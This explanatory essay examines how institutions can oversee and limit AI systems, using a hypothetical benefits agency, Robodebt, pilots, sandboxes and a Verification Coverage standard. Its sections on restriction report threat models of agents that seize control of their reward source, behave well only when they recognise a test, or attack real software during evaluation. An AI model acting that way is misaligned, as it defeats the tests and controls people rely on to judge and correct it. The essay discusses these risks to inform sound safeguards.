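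Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though people mostly can't. The policies therefore make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can cite the reviewer as a reason for confidence. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

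Agencies still have reasons to keep the reviewers. People who catch four out of five misread digits prevent some wrongful refusals, and a claimant may value having someone to speak to. Green proposes requiring the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then submitting both to the public for approval. The evidence would be hard to produce, since few agencies have measured how many errors their reviewers catch.

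Some agencies may not have the staff to review an AI system's work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and contract cuts. Rojas would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department had strong risk management and well-separated networks. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping people involved. Rojas's conditions concern network security, so his remark is weak evidence about benefit decisions, but any agency can check whether it has enough staff for human review.

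Suppose the benefits agency's system flags 10,000 of its 100,000 claims a year and a proper review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, which is just over three full-time caseworkers at 1,500 hours each. If cuts leave only two caseworkers, they must either shorten each review to 18 minutes or leave 4,000 flagged claims a year unreviewed. The agency can do this calculation before it signs a contract.

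The institution could also use a second AI system as the reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in short financial briefs and had a Claude model check them against company filings. The model caught about a third of the errors with one lookup per brief and all of them with nine. That is better than most people did in these experiments, but the model could look up the correct value for every figure, which isn't possible for a disputed point of benefits law.

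### Planting errors in the queue

Airports have a well-established way to test human reviewers. Software adds pictures of weapons and other prohibited items to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU also limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time to keep their performance from declining.

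The benefits agency could do something similar. Suppose the system recommends refusals and a caseworker has to confirm each one. Over several months, the agency slips 300 wrong recommendations into the queue, 100 each of three kinds: misread digits, figures from the wrong payslip and misapplied rules. If caseworkers do as well as the people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the result is

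(82 + 77 + 31) / 300 = 190 / 300 = 63 per cent

with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Someone must intercept the planted refusals that get through, so that no real claimant receives one.

The 63 per cent catch rate applies only to that mixture of errors. If 80 per cent of the system's real mistakes are misapplied rules and the rest are split equally between the other two kinds, the catch rate falls to about 41 per cent. With 200 wrongful recommendations a year, caseworkers would then miss about 119 instead of 73. The agency should therefore find out what kinds of mistake the system makes before it decides which errors to plant.

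Some errors never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends for review. If an agency's caseworkers see only half of the system's mistakes and catch 63 per cent of those, they correct less than a third of the total.

The agency also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, since a caseworker who overturns every refusal catches every error. It should be cautious about judging individuals from a small number of cases. A caseworker who catches 19 of 30 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 45 to 80 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining a lot of data before assessing a single airport screener.

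Like the grid operators in their simulator, reviewers may be more alert during a test. Airports reduce this problem by planting test items all the time, so that testing is part of the ordinary work. The agency could do the same, and use its ordinary records as a further check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is wrong. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing, regardless of what the written process requires.

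### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was one of the worst failures of an automated benefits system, and it did not need advanced AI. It looked for people who had been overpaid by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

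The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay years of childcare benefits in full over small mistakes. It chose whom to investigate partly by using a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as one indicator. The model learned from past cases, but it was far simpler than a language model, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh without it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

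| Check before use | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software follow its specification? | Would have passed | Would probably have passed |
| Is the method lawful? | Would have failed | Might have caught the use of nationality, but not the repayment rule |
| Do experienced staff reach the same answer on a sample of old cases? | Would have failed | Might have revealed honest parents among the suspects |
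| Does the answer change if only nationality changes? | Would have passed | Would have failed |

A legal check is of little use unless somebody has the authority to stop the project if lawyers find it unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that Robodebt's averaging method was not consistent with the law, and that officials went ahead anyway.

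The Dutch repayment rule is a harder case, because the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Officials could have seen the danger in advance only by working out what the rule would do to a family that filled in a form wrongly. A check on human oversight would also have found that officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the score, as Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

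### Can people contest a decision?

If reviewers miss an error, the person it harms may be the only one left to catch it. The agency can measure how often people catch such errors, first in a trial and then from its own records.

The checks should start with whether the institution properly notifies people of decisions about them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, some letters went to old addresses, and people could not dispute a debt they had never heard of. Because a record that the agency sent a letter is not enough, staff could telephone 200 people after a decision and count how many received the letter, understood it and knew how to appeal.

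The letter also has to give reasons the recipient can act on. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that in California's food assistance programme, the notice is often the only publicly visible justification for a decision. Even a true reason may not tell the recipient everything they need to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that US rules exclude from public housing both because it has too many assets and because it owns a suitable home. A language model's explanation mentions only the assets. The family could bring its assets below the limit, reapply and be refused again.

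Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals like this one. In 37 per cent of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal. The strongest models, however, gave a workable explanation for 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons. The agency could run the same test on its own letters by changing only the facts each letter cites, applying the official rules again and counting how many claims now pass.

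The agency should report response times for the slowest tenth of appeals separately, because an average can hide long delays. If nine appeals in ten take 10 days and the tenth takes 200, the average is 29 days, which matches none of the actual waits. The agency should also estimate the number of appeals before launch, because a system that speeds up refusals can produce more appeals than staff can hear. If 50 appeals arrive each week and staff can decide 40, the backlog after a year is 520.

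The success rate of appeals is the easiest of these figures to misread. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 30 win. That 60 per cent success rate may overstate how often the agency is wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A rate of 5 per cent could mean that the decisions are good or that the appeal body rarely disagrees with the agency. To estimate how many refusals are wrong, the agency could ask experienced staff to reconsider a random sample of 200 refusals that nobody appealed. If 10 were wrong, there are probably about 48 wrongful refusals among the 950 that nobody appealed, and appeals have corrected only 30 out of roughly 78.

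A successful appeal may also help only the person who brought it. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The government did not challenge the rulings but kept using the method for more than two years. The benefits agency should record what it changed after each successful appeal and whether it reopened other claims with the same error.

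## Do unverifiable conditions justify limiting AI to research or bounded uses?

Careful reviewers and quick appeals can correct many of the benefits agency's mistakes, but they can't establish how its system would behave in situations that nobody has tested. Some people conclude that AI systems should stay in research, or in narrow uses that an institution can reverse, until better evidence exists. Their argument has four premises:

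1. The system is acceptable only if it meets a condition that nobody can verify beforehand.
2. If it does not meet the condition, the harm could be severe and permanent.
3. Monitoring and correction would come too late to prevent most of that harm.
4. Limiting the system would prevent most of the harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, the institution should limit the system until someone can verify the condition. The argument is strong for some systems, but an unverifiable property isn't enough by itself to justify a limit. For example, nobody can verify that the agency's language model has no hidden aims. But if the system can only flag claims, and the payment software releases the money after ten days even when a claim is flagged, using the system may be acceptable whatever its aims are.

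### Agents that nobody can test safely

The most restrictive proposal, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), is to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These agents choose the plan that seems most likely to achieve a goal over a long period. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. A very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues propose a ban because they think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency.

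In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained why testing is difficult. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous because it might succeed. A simulated opportunity is safe, but an agent that recognises the simulation can behave well until its release. Years of successful tests on agents that mistook the simulation for reality would then provide no evidence about the first agent that recognised it. The UK AI Security Institute encountered milder forms of both problems when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and when newer models suspected that they were in a simulation.

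In arguing that such an agent would seize control, Cohen assumes that it understands the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally when it is uncertain, and can experiment with the source of its rewards without losing much. Cohen also assumes that a takeover is possible. The argument does not show that developers will build an agent like this. Cohen accepts that a ban would prohibit some harmless systems, and would relax it once researchers could verify that an agent was safe.

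People who take the warning seriously disagree about the remedy. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds the case against ever developing such agents compelling, while the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to be very cautious. Limiting these agents to research would not address Cohen and colleagues' concern, because in their view the danger begins when a laboratory builds one. Their argument also gives little reason to restrict a system that sorts benefit claims one at a time.

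### Guarantees, and systems without goals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow more. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre opposes building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, but supports "tool AI" that people can control. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, and wants any system that acts on its own to have guaranteed limits on what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it.

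The benefits agency could offer such a guarantee about wrongful refusals, setting a limit of 1 in 10,000 and citing 30,000 faultless trials as evidence. Nobody could credibly estimate the chance that a large model has hidden aims. Aguirre's standard would therefore permit many narrow uses and exclude broad autonomy, which seems about right. It is weaker where it relies on people to make the important decisions, since reviewers often confirm a machine's mistakes.

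The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove the need for some of these guarantees by building AI without goals. His *AI Scientists* (2023) described current safety tests as "spot checks" and suggested banning powerful autonomous systems "unless proven safe". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) developed the alternative, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not act. It could help researchers directly, or estimate the risk that another system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that risk was too high.

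Bengio's organisation, LawZero, published a mathematical safety case for the design in July 2026. According to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their goals. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate people. LawZero concludes that the chance of training producing a dangerous system is extremely small under stated assumptions, which it proposes to test by experiment.

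The safety case does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor, all of which matter to an institution. A predictor with no goals could still misread a payslip and delay a claimant's money. A forecast can also help make itself true. If the system predicts that seasonal workers commit more fraud, the agency may investigate them more and so find more fraud among them. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system has no influence. This should reduce the problem, but it would not stop officials from acting on the answers.

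Critics also doubted that a system without goals would meet the demand for agents. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same mathematics could produce an agent with guarantees. Wiblin, the interviewer, also reported the objection that the design may arrive too late to matter because other AI is advancing so fast.

### Does a safe task need only a safe system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that limiting a powerful system to safe tasks would work. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI used only to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. To be that persuasive, it would need to understand people in detail and plan around their reactions. It could use the same abilities for other purposes, just as a system trained to drive red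 cars could also drive blue ones.

They accept that some tasks are narrow enough to be safe, such as writing mathematical proofs for a separate program to check. But they can't think of a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. They think any system capable enough to prevent a catastrophe would also be capable enough to cause one.

This is a serious objection to plans for saving the world with a restricted AI. It matters less to the benefits agency, which only needs its claims sorted. But part of the objection still applies, because the agency's general-purpose model keeps its other abilities even when given a narrow job. An instruction to only sort claims is therefore a weaker limit than a database account that cannot change payment records.

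### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that AI's risks are hard to identify before deployment. They see this as a reason to rely less on advance restrictions and more on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their suggestions include early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks.

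They also warn that restricting who can build powerful AI could make society more fragile. If many services depended on a few companies' models, one weakness could affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And they object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

These objections have less force when a public agency restricts its own use of AI, because it isn't limiting anyone else's freedom. Claimants could make a similar complaint if the agency forced them to rely on a system whose safety reasonable people doubted. Narayanan and Kapoor accept strict limits on highly consequential uses. They object to applying labels such as "high-risk" to a whole field like benefits, because deciding a claim is far riskier than reading a scanned page. That is a good reason to attach limits to tasks rather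 than to whole fields, though reading a page also carries risk if the system can refuse a claim before anyone checks the figures.

One of their own examples shows where resilience falls short. A sepsis warning tool made by the health software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The information it had learned from included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Monitoring can reveal such a fault and lead a hospital to stop using the tool, but it cannot help a patient who has already died. A trial in which doctors did not rely on the warnings would probably have revealed the same fault with much less danger.

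### Surgeons, caseworkers and copies

A common reply to demands for restriction is that people are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well anyone can understand human decisions. The comparison with licensed surgeons in *The Open-Box Fallacy* relies on the same idea.

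In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill replies that human opacity is less dangerous because people's hidden mental processes are similar and change slowly, so others have a good idea of what to expect. AI systems differ more and change faster, and could discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. Hill adds that the difference might disappear if people had long observed a single kind of AI that changed slowly. So an agency that keeps the same model version and collects years of results makes the comparison with a surgeon somewhat fairer.

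Passing a licensing exam is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many other things a lawyer needs to do, because these abilities tend to go together in people. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, and that this is very little evidence of whether it could practise law. However, an agency can test a model on 30,000 claims before it starts work, far more than it could test a caseworker on.

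Copying a model changes how harm is distributed. Suppose 1 per cent of the candidates who pass a licensing process are bad. An agency with 1,000 licensed caseworkers will have about ten bad ones, who handle about 1 per cent of its claims. If it replaces them all with copies of one licensed model, there is a 1 per cent chance that the system handles every claim badly. The expected number of badly handled claims is the same, but if harm grows with the square of the share of claims affected, the expected harm is about 90 times greater with the model. An advantage of copying is that one correction can reach every copy overnight.

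Using several vendors' models would reduce this danger if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had independently picked a quarter of applicants at random.

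The comparison with random choices exaggerates the problem, because good human recruiters would also agree about some unsuitable applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly points out that models can agree simply because some questions are harder than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, but these may partly reflect surprising events that most human forecasters would also have missed. Still, consulting a second model probably gives a less independent opinion than consulting a second surgeon.

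Shared systems are not always worse for the people they judge. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare when everyone uses it. It also cites Peng and Garg's finding that a shared rule can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes less predictable for those at high risk.

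Strategic behaviour is the greatest difficulty in comparing AI systems with surgeons. Surgeons can also hide mistakes, but they fear losing their income or licence, and their colleagues know the signs of dishonesty. Fines cannot deter a model in the same way, so liability has to fall on the vendor or the agency. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its examination results and its record under obvious monitoring are both unreliable.

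In practice, AI systems are often approved without ongoing supervision. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a review which found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a forward-looking study of their performance after sale. The comparison with surgeons supports using AI only where an institution monitors the system and can remove it. Even then, the comparison works best for systems with little scope to act strategically.

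### A simple decision model

Some of the disagreement is about numbers. Suppose that full use of a system would bring the public 10 units of benefit if the system is sound but 1,000 units of harm if it has a hidden flaw. The rule for admitting a system was that p, the chance that it is flawed, must be below R / (A + R), where R is the benefit lost by refusing a sound system and A is the harm from admitting a flawed one. Full use is therefore better than refusal when p is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. A bounded use that would bring 1 unit of benefit if the system is sound and 20 units of harm if it is flawed is better than refusal when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

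Compared with bounded use, full use adds 9 to the benefit and 980 to the loss, so by the same rule it is better only when p is below 9/989, or 0.91 per cent. The agency should therefore choose full use below 0.91 per cent, bounded use from there to 4.8 per cent, and refusal above that. The next table shows how these limits change with the circumstances.

| Situation | Benefit if sound | Loss if flawed | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
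|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Full use, but the agency stops it after a tenth of the loss | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Full use, replacing a bad human process that already costs 40 | 50 | 960 | 5.0% |
| Bounded use | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Bounded use with permanent harm | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| A tenth of the claims, with loss proportional to scale | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| A tenth of the claims, with loss growing as the square of scale | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |

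Making a use smaller does not by itself justify accepting a greater chance of a flaw. If the agency gives the system a tenth of the claims and both the benefit and the loss fall to a tenth, the acceptable chance stays the same. The original bounded use justifies accepting a greater chance because it cuts the benefit to a tenth but the loss to a fiftieth. A small use that does permanent harm can be harder to justify than a large one that the agency can stop in time.

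Losses often grow faster than the number of people affected. Relatives may lend a family money when its payment is late, but they may be short of money themselves if every payment in the town is late.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate p. Insurers can calculate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the model's results range from full use to refusal. The model can still show which changes matter. For example, if capping payment delays cut the loss from 1,000 to 100, the acceptable chance of a flaw would rise from 1 to 9.1 per cent, and the agency could introduce the cap without knowing p.

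### What refusal costs

The third row of the table matters because rejecting an AI system can do a lot of harm when the human process is bad. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 1 eligible claim in 100, while the AI system wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 eligible claims a year, each year of delay means 900 additional wrongful refusals. The Psychologist reports that researchers argue society may be harmed by holding a more accurate algorithm to a stricter standard than less accurate people. The magazine rightly adds that the algorithm must first be shown to be more accurate.

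Aguirre acknowledges that delaying advanced AI would delay medical advances, but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument is persuasive for a risk to civilisation but much less so for a benefits office, because a better system in 2030 does nothing for people who lose their homes this year.

The agency should also compare the system with the best alternative, which may not be its current process. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, recommends that institutions accept non-deployment and non-AI alternatives as legitimate safety measures when they can't adequately control the risks. The agency could hire more caseworkers or shorten its claim form. If either would prevent most of the 900 wrongful refusals, the agency would lose much less by rejecting the AI system.

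Limiting AI to research or bounded uses also limits what regulators can learn about its harms. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. The journal's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

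Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns over time, but find that the best adoption path is gradual. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. They add that companies adopt too freely when they don't bear all the damage. The benefits vendor is in that position if claimants bear the harm from its errors.

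How much an institution can learn from a trial depends on how likely the trial is to reveal a flaw. Suppose p is 3 per cent, so that bounded use is the better choice under the simple model. If a trial would reveal a flaw half the time, a clean result lowers p only to about 1.5 per cent, still too high for full use. The trial would need at least a 70 per cent chance of revealing the flaw to bring p below 0.91 per cent. Learning by doing may well offer that chance for misread payslips, but almost none for an agent that behaved badly only once it had enough power, which is the case that worries Cohen and colleagues.

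### Who has to prove what?

When nobody can verify a condition, the choice of who must prove it can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. If the vendor must prove that its model has no hidden aims, the agency will never buy it. The agency can buy any model if claimants must instead prove that it has hidden aims, because they have even less access to the evidence than the vendor does.

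There are good reasons to put the burden on the vendor. It knows the most about the system and profits from the sale, and claimants did not ask to take the risk. Bengio and colleagues go further for catastrophes, where the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They apply the precautionary principle, by which they mean evaluating risks carefully before taking them and avoiding experiments that could be catastrophic. A few wrongly delayed payments would not be catastrophic, although a system that could wrongly stop every payment in the state might come closer.

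Developers have already used a less extreme rule, which is to add safeguards when in doubt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would reveal dangerous knowledge about weapons. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT Agent, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached OpenAI's "high" capability level.

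This rule seems reasonable, but its value depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that AI developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge their own protections. A burden of proof means little if the company that bears it also decides whether it has been met. At the benefits agency, the state auditor would be a better judge than either the vendor or a director who has already announced the system.

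### Does competition make restraint pointless?

A developer that delays a powerful system may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can make developers less cautious, and Cohen's interviewer expected it to discourage safer but less convenient designs. In one of Cohen's designs, an agent works in a sealed room and its task ends before anyone opens the door, so it gains nothing from influencing the world outside. This isolation also prevents it from interacting quickly with the rest of the economy.

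Competition is therefore a strong reason not to rely on voluntary restraint by developers. Supporters of limits reply that governments should bind every developer at once. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this is feasible, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building capable models keeps falling. Bengio also recognises that international coordination might have to go beyond what governments usually manage.

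Most public institutions face much weaker competitive pressure. Claimants can't move to a rival benefits agency, so the agency loses no customers if it waits a year. A limit is also easier to enforce on an agency than on every laboratory in the world, because the agency has a known address, a budget and an auditor. Restricting institutional uses can therefore make sense even if a worldwide ban on building certain systems would fail.

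The pressure on an agency usually comes from its budget. If the agency has already dismissed the caseworkers the system was supposed to replace, it may be unable to return to the old process, even though the use once looked reversible.

### A different limit for each kind of untestable condition

Restricting an AI system "until someone can test it" makes sense only if research might produce the missing test. Whether research could do so depends on which of the four senses of "cannot be tested" applies, so the different senses support different restrictions.

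| Why nobody can test the condition | Restriction it supports | Would keeping the system in research help? |
|---|---|---|
| No finite set of tests could settle it | Limit the system's powers so that its use is acceptable either way | Perhaps, if researchers find another kind of evidence |
| It would take too many trials | Limit the harm one failure can do, or add an independent check | Only a little, because the arithmetic stays the same |
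| It appears only after deployment | Limit the place and time, and keep the old process running | No, because nobody would observe it |
| It is not an empirical question | Leave the decision to people with the authority to make it | No |

The case for keeping a system in research is strongest when no tests could establish whether it meets the conditions for its role and nobody can limit its powers enough. A highly capable agent that runs a state's payment system, writes its own software and negotiates with banks might be an example. Waiting would serve a purpose if better methods of inspecting models could one day reveal hidden aims. If even building the agent is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues fear, research needs limits too.

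Research alone is a poor response to the risk of rare failures. The grid company would need 300 years of ordinary recommendations to show that its adviser was safe without a limiter, and more time in the laboratory would provide little of that evidence. The company should restrict the adviser to recommendations that the limiter can check.

The agency can find out whether caseworkers will gradually stop reading the files only by letting some of them use the system. Keeping the system in research would leave that question open indefinitely. A small trial is justified if the agency can repair the harm from a bad result and has enough caseworkers to take over again.

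Concerns about legitimacy support a restriction that should remain whatever the test results. Where no suitable check exists, *The Open-Box Fallacy* would let AI support decisions as long as a named person is accountable, but would not let it make consequential decisions alone. The city council could use software to estimate how closing the shopping street would affect traffic, and leave the choice to councillors.

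## How can a limited deployment be set up, and when may it be widened?

Suppose the benefits agency tries its claims system on a small scale. It has to decide what the system may do and for whom, and which results would justify giving it more work or taking work away. It also has to check that the system stays within those limits, because it may be able to exceed a limit that is only written down.

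### Ways to bound a use

| Limit | Example at the benefits agency | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The system may pass or flag a claim but never refuse one | Caseworkers start treating a flag as a refusal |
| Population | Claims from one region | People move and their records don't |
| Permissions | The system's account can read payment records but not change them | An administrator gives it more access during maintenance |
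| Volume | At most 100 claims a day | Managers raise the cap in a busy month |
| Duration | Permission ends after a year | Managers renew it without looking at the results |
| Reversibility | The payment software releases the money after ten days, even if a claim is still flagged | The claimant has already missed a rent payment |

Software can enforce the limits on permissions, volume and duration, so engineers can test them before the trial. The limit on the task is harder to enforce because it depends partly on how caseworkers react to a flag.

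### The usual stages

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the system decides each new claim, but caseworkers don't see its answers and work as before. The system gets real claims as they arrive, and its mistakes can't harm claimants. But this stage doesn't show how people respond to the system.

In the second stage, the system gives advice, but caseworkers still make every decision. The agency can now learn whether the advice makes the caseworkers' decisions better or worse.

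In the third, the system makes some decisions itself and caseworkers review a share of them. They could start with the decisions in which the system reports the least confidence. *The Checking Problem* recommends choosing the confidence cut-off for review on half of the cases and testing it on the other half, because a cut-off may work well only on the cases used to choose it. If the system doesn't report its confidence, caseworkers can't select decisions this way.

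The last stage is wider use, preferably one region or type of claim at a time.

California has similar stages for driverless cars. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular failure shows only that the failure happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. The required mileage can therefore reveal common faults, but the safety case that the state also requires has to address rare ones.

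### Pilots under the US memorandum

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), issued by OMB, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI and exempts pilots from them on four conditions. The pilot must be "of limited scale and duration". The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. When possible, people must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

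The exemption makes sense, since an agency can't measure a system's real effects before anyone uses it. But the memorandum doesn't specify how large a limited pilot may be or how long it may last. A federal agency could start one in a single office, add offices every few months and renew it each year. After three years, most claimants might depend on a system that had never undergone the full checks. Outsiders might not notice the expansion, because the memorandum requires a public summary of each waiver but not of each pilot.

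Letting people opt out is fair to them but can distort the results. If people with complicated claims are more likely to refuse, the pilot will make the system look more accurate than it is. The agency can reduce this problem by first running the system in the background on everyone's claims.

### The EU's sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a new system under an authority's supervision. The EU AI Act's *Chapter VI* requires every member state to have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The company and the authority agree on a plan with a time limit. If the plan includes tests in real conditions, it must state their location, population and duration. In 2026, the EU also decided to allow such tests outside sandboxes for AI in more kinds of regulated products.

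This arrangement is better than the American exemption in one respect, because an outside authority agrees to the limits. Afterwards, the authority gives the company an exit report, which the company may use as evidence when it assesses whether its system complies with the Act. The CADE Project's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that under the draft rules the exit report is not a declaration of conformity. The weakness is that a benefits agency could easily mistake it for one, especially if the vendor presents it as official approval.

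The authorities may also differ in strictness. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have more resources than others and that companies might choose the least stringent sandbox. Publishing results would make this easier to detect, and Digital Policy Alert notes that the draft rules require public annual reports.

### Verification Coverage

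*The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes a standard called Verification Coverage for deciding whether an institution may use a system for a particular purpose. It has six components, and each gets a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, or a 0 if not. The result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

The system therefore cannot be authorized if any of the six values is 0. If all six are 1, officials may consider the system but do not have to approve it. The table applies the standard to the third stage of the agency's trial, using invented evidence.

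| Component | What the standard asks for | What the agency has | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | The share of real use that falls inside the approved scope | Logs show 96 per cent, and software sends the rest to caseworkers | 1 |
| Verifier strength | A way to check each output | A program compares every decision with the claim file, and caseworkers read every flag | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan to detect failures and changes | Staff decide 500 random claims again each month, with extra claims from seasonal workers | 1 |
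| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the use | The director signed the authorization | 1 |
| Contestability | A way to obtain reasons and appeal, with measured response times and outcomes | Claimants can appeal a refusal, but nobody tells them about a flag | 0 |
| Revocation readiness | Triggers set in advance, a named decision-maker and a measured time to act | Written triggers, and a drill in which staff stopped the system in 40 minutes | 1 |

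The agency may not start this stage yet, because a flagged claimant could not find out why the money was late. An average would give 0.83, which sounds close to ready but hides this problem. The agency could send a letter within two days of each flag, naming the document in question and a person to call. It could try the letters on claims that caseworkers flag, measure the response times and then apply the standard again.

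### What a yes-or-no score hides

None of the six components sets a maximum error rate. A system that wrongly flagged one claim in ten could score 1 on all six if the agency documented its checks, monitoring and appeals well. *The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes using the standard alongside measures of capability, so the agency also needs a limit on errors.

A score of 1 can also cover very different levels of quality. An appeal process that takes 10 days and one that takes 200 could both count as present. Much depends on who decides what is sufficient. The paper grades five fields as high, medium or low on each component, and each field has at least one low grade. Medicine and credit are low on monitoring, employment on revocation, and driverless cars and other critical infrastructure on contestability. Criminal justice is low on four components. The standard would withhold authorization in all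 five fields if "low" counts as 0, but it might withhold very little if only a complete absence does.

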